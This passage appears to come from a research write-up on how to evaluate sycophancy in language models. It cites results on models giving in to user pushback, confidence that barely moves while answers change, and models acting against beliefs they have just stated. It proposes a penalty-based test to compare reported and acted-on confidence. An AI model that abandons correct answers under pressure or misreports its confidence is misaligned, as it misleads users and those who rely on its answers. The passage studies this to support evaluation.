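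Held-out types of pressure matter because success on one type is weak evidence of success on another. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to a user who merely wanted a certain answer 57.7% of the time, and a prompt against sycophancy cut that rate to 4.3%. When the user claimed to have reasoned their way to the answer, the same prompt cut the rate only from 89.7% to 79.2%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that existing sycophancy benchmarks fix the number of turns, the content of the pushback and whether it names an answer. An evaluator should vary all three and include evidence that implies the right answer without stating it.

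For repeated challenges, the evaluator should measure the probability of the original answer after every message. Huang and colleagues found that some answers flipped early after a steep drop in confidence, while confidence in others fell gradually, and a single final measurement would miss the difference. The evaluator should keep tracking the original answer because models' reported confidence in *Geometric Parrots* barely moved even when three identical assertions had changed the answer. The order of independent arguments shouldn't matter, but it did in the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), even when models were prompted to follow Bayes' rule.

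The last check is necessary because models sometimes act against beliefs they have just written down, as Sin and colleagues found. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) therefore measures coherence separately for stated beliefs and for beliefs read from a model's activations. A simple behavioural test, run in a copy of the conversation, offers the model one point for a right answer, a loss of three for a wrong one and nothing for declining to answer. Answering has a positive expected score only if the model's probability of being right is above 0.75. A model that reports 0.80 before a strong objection and 0.50 after it should therefore answer in the first case and decline in the second. The evaluator can vary the penalty to find the probability the model is acting on and compare it with the one it reports.
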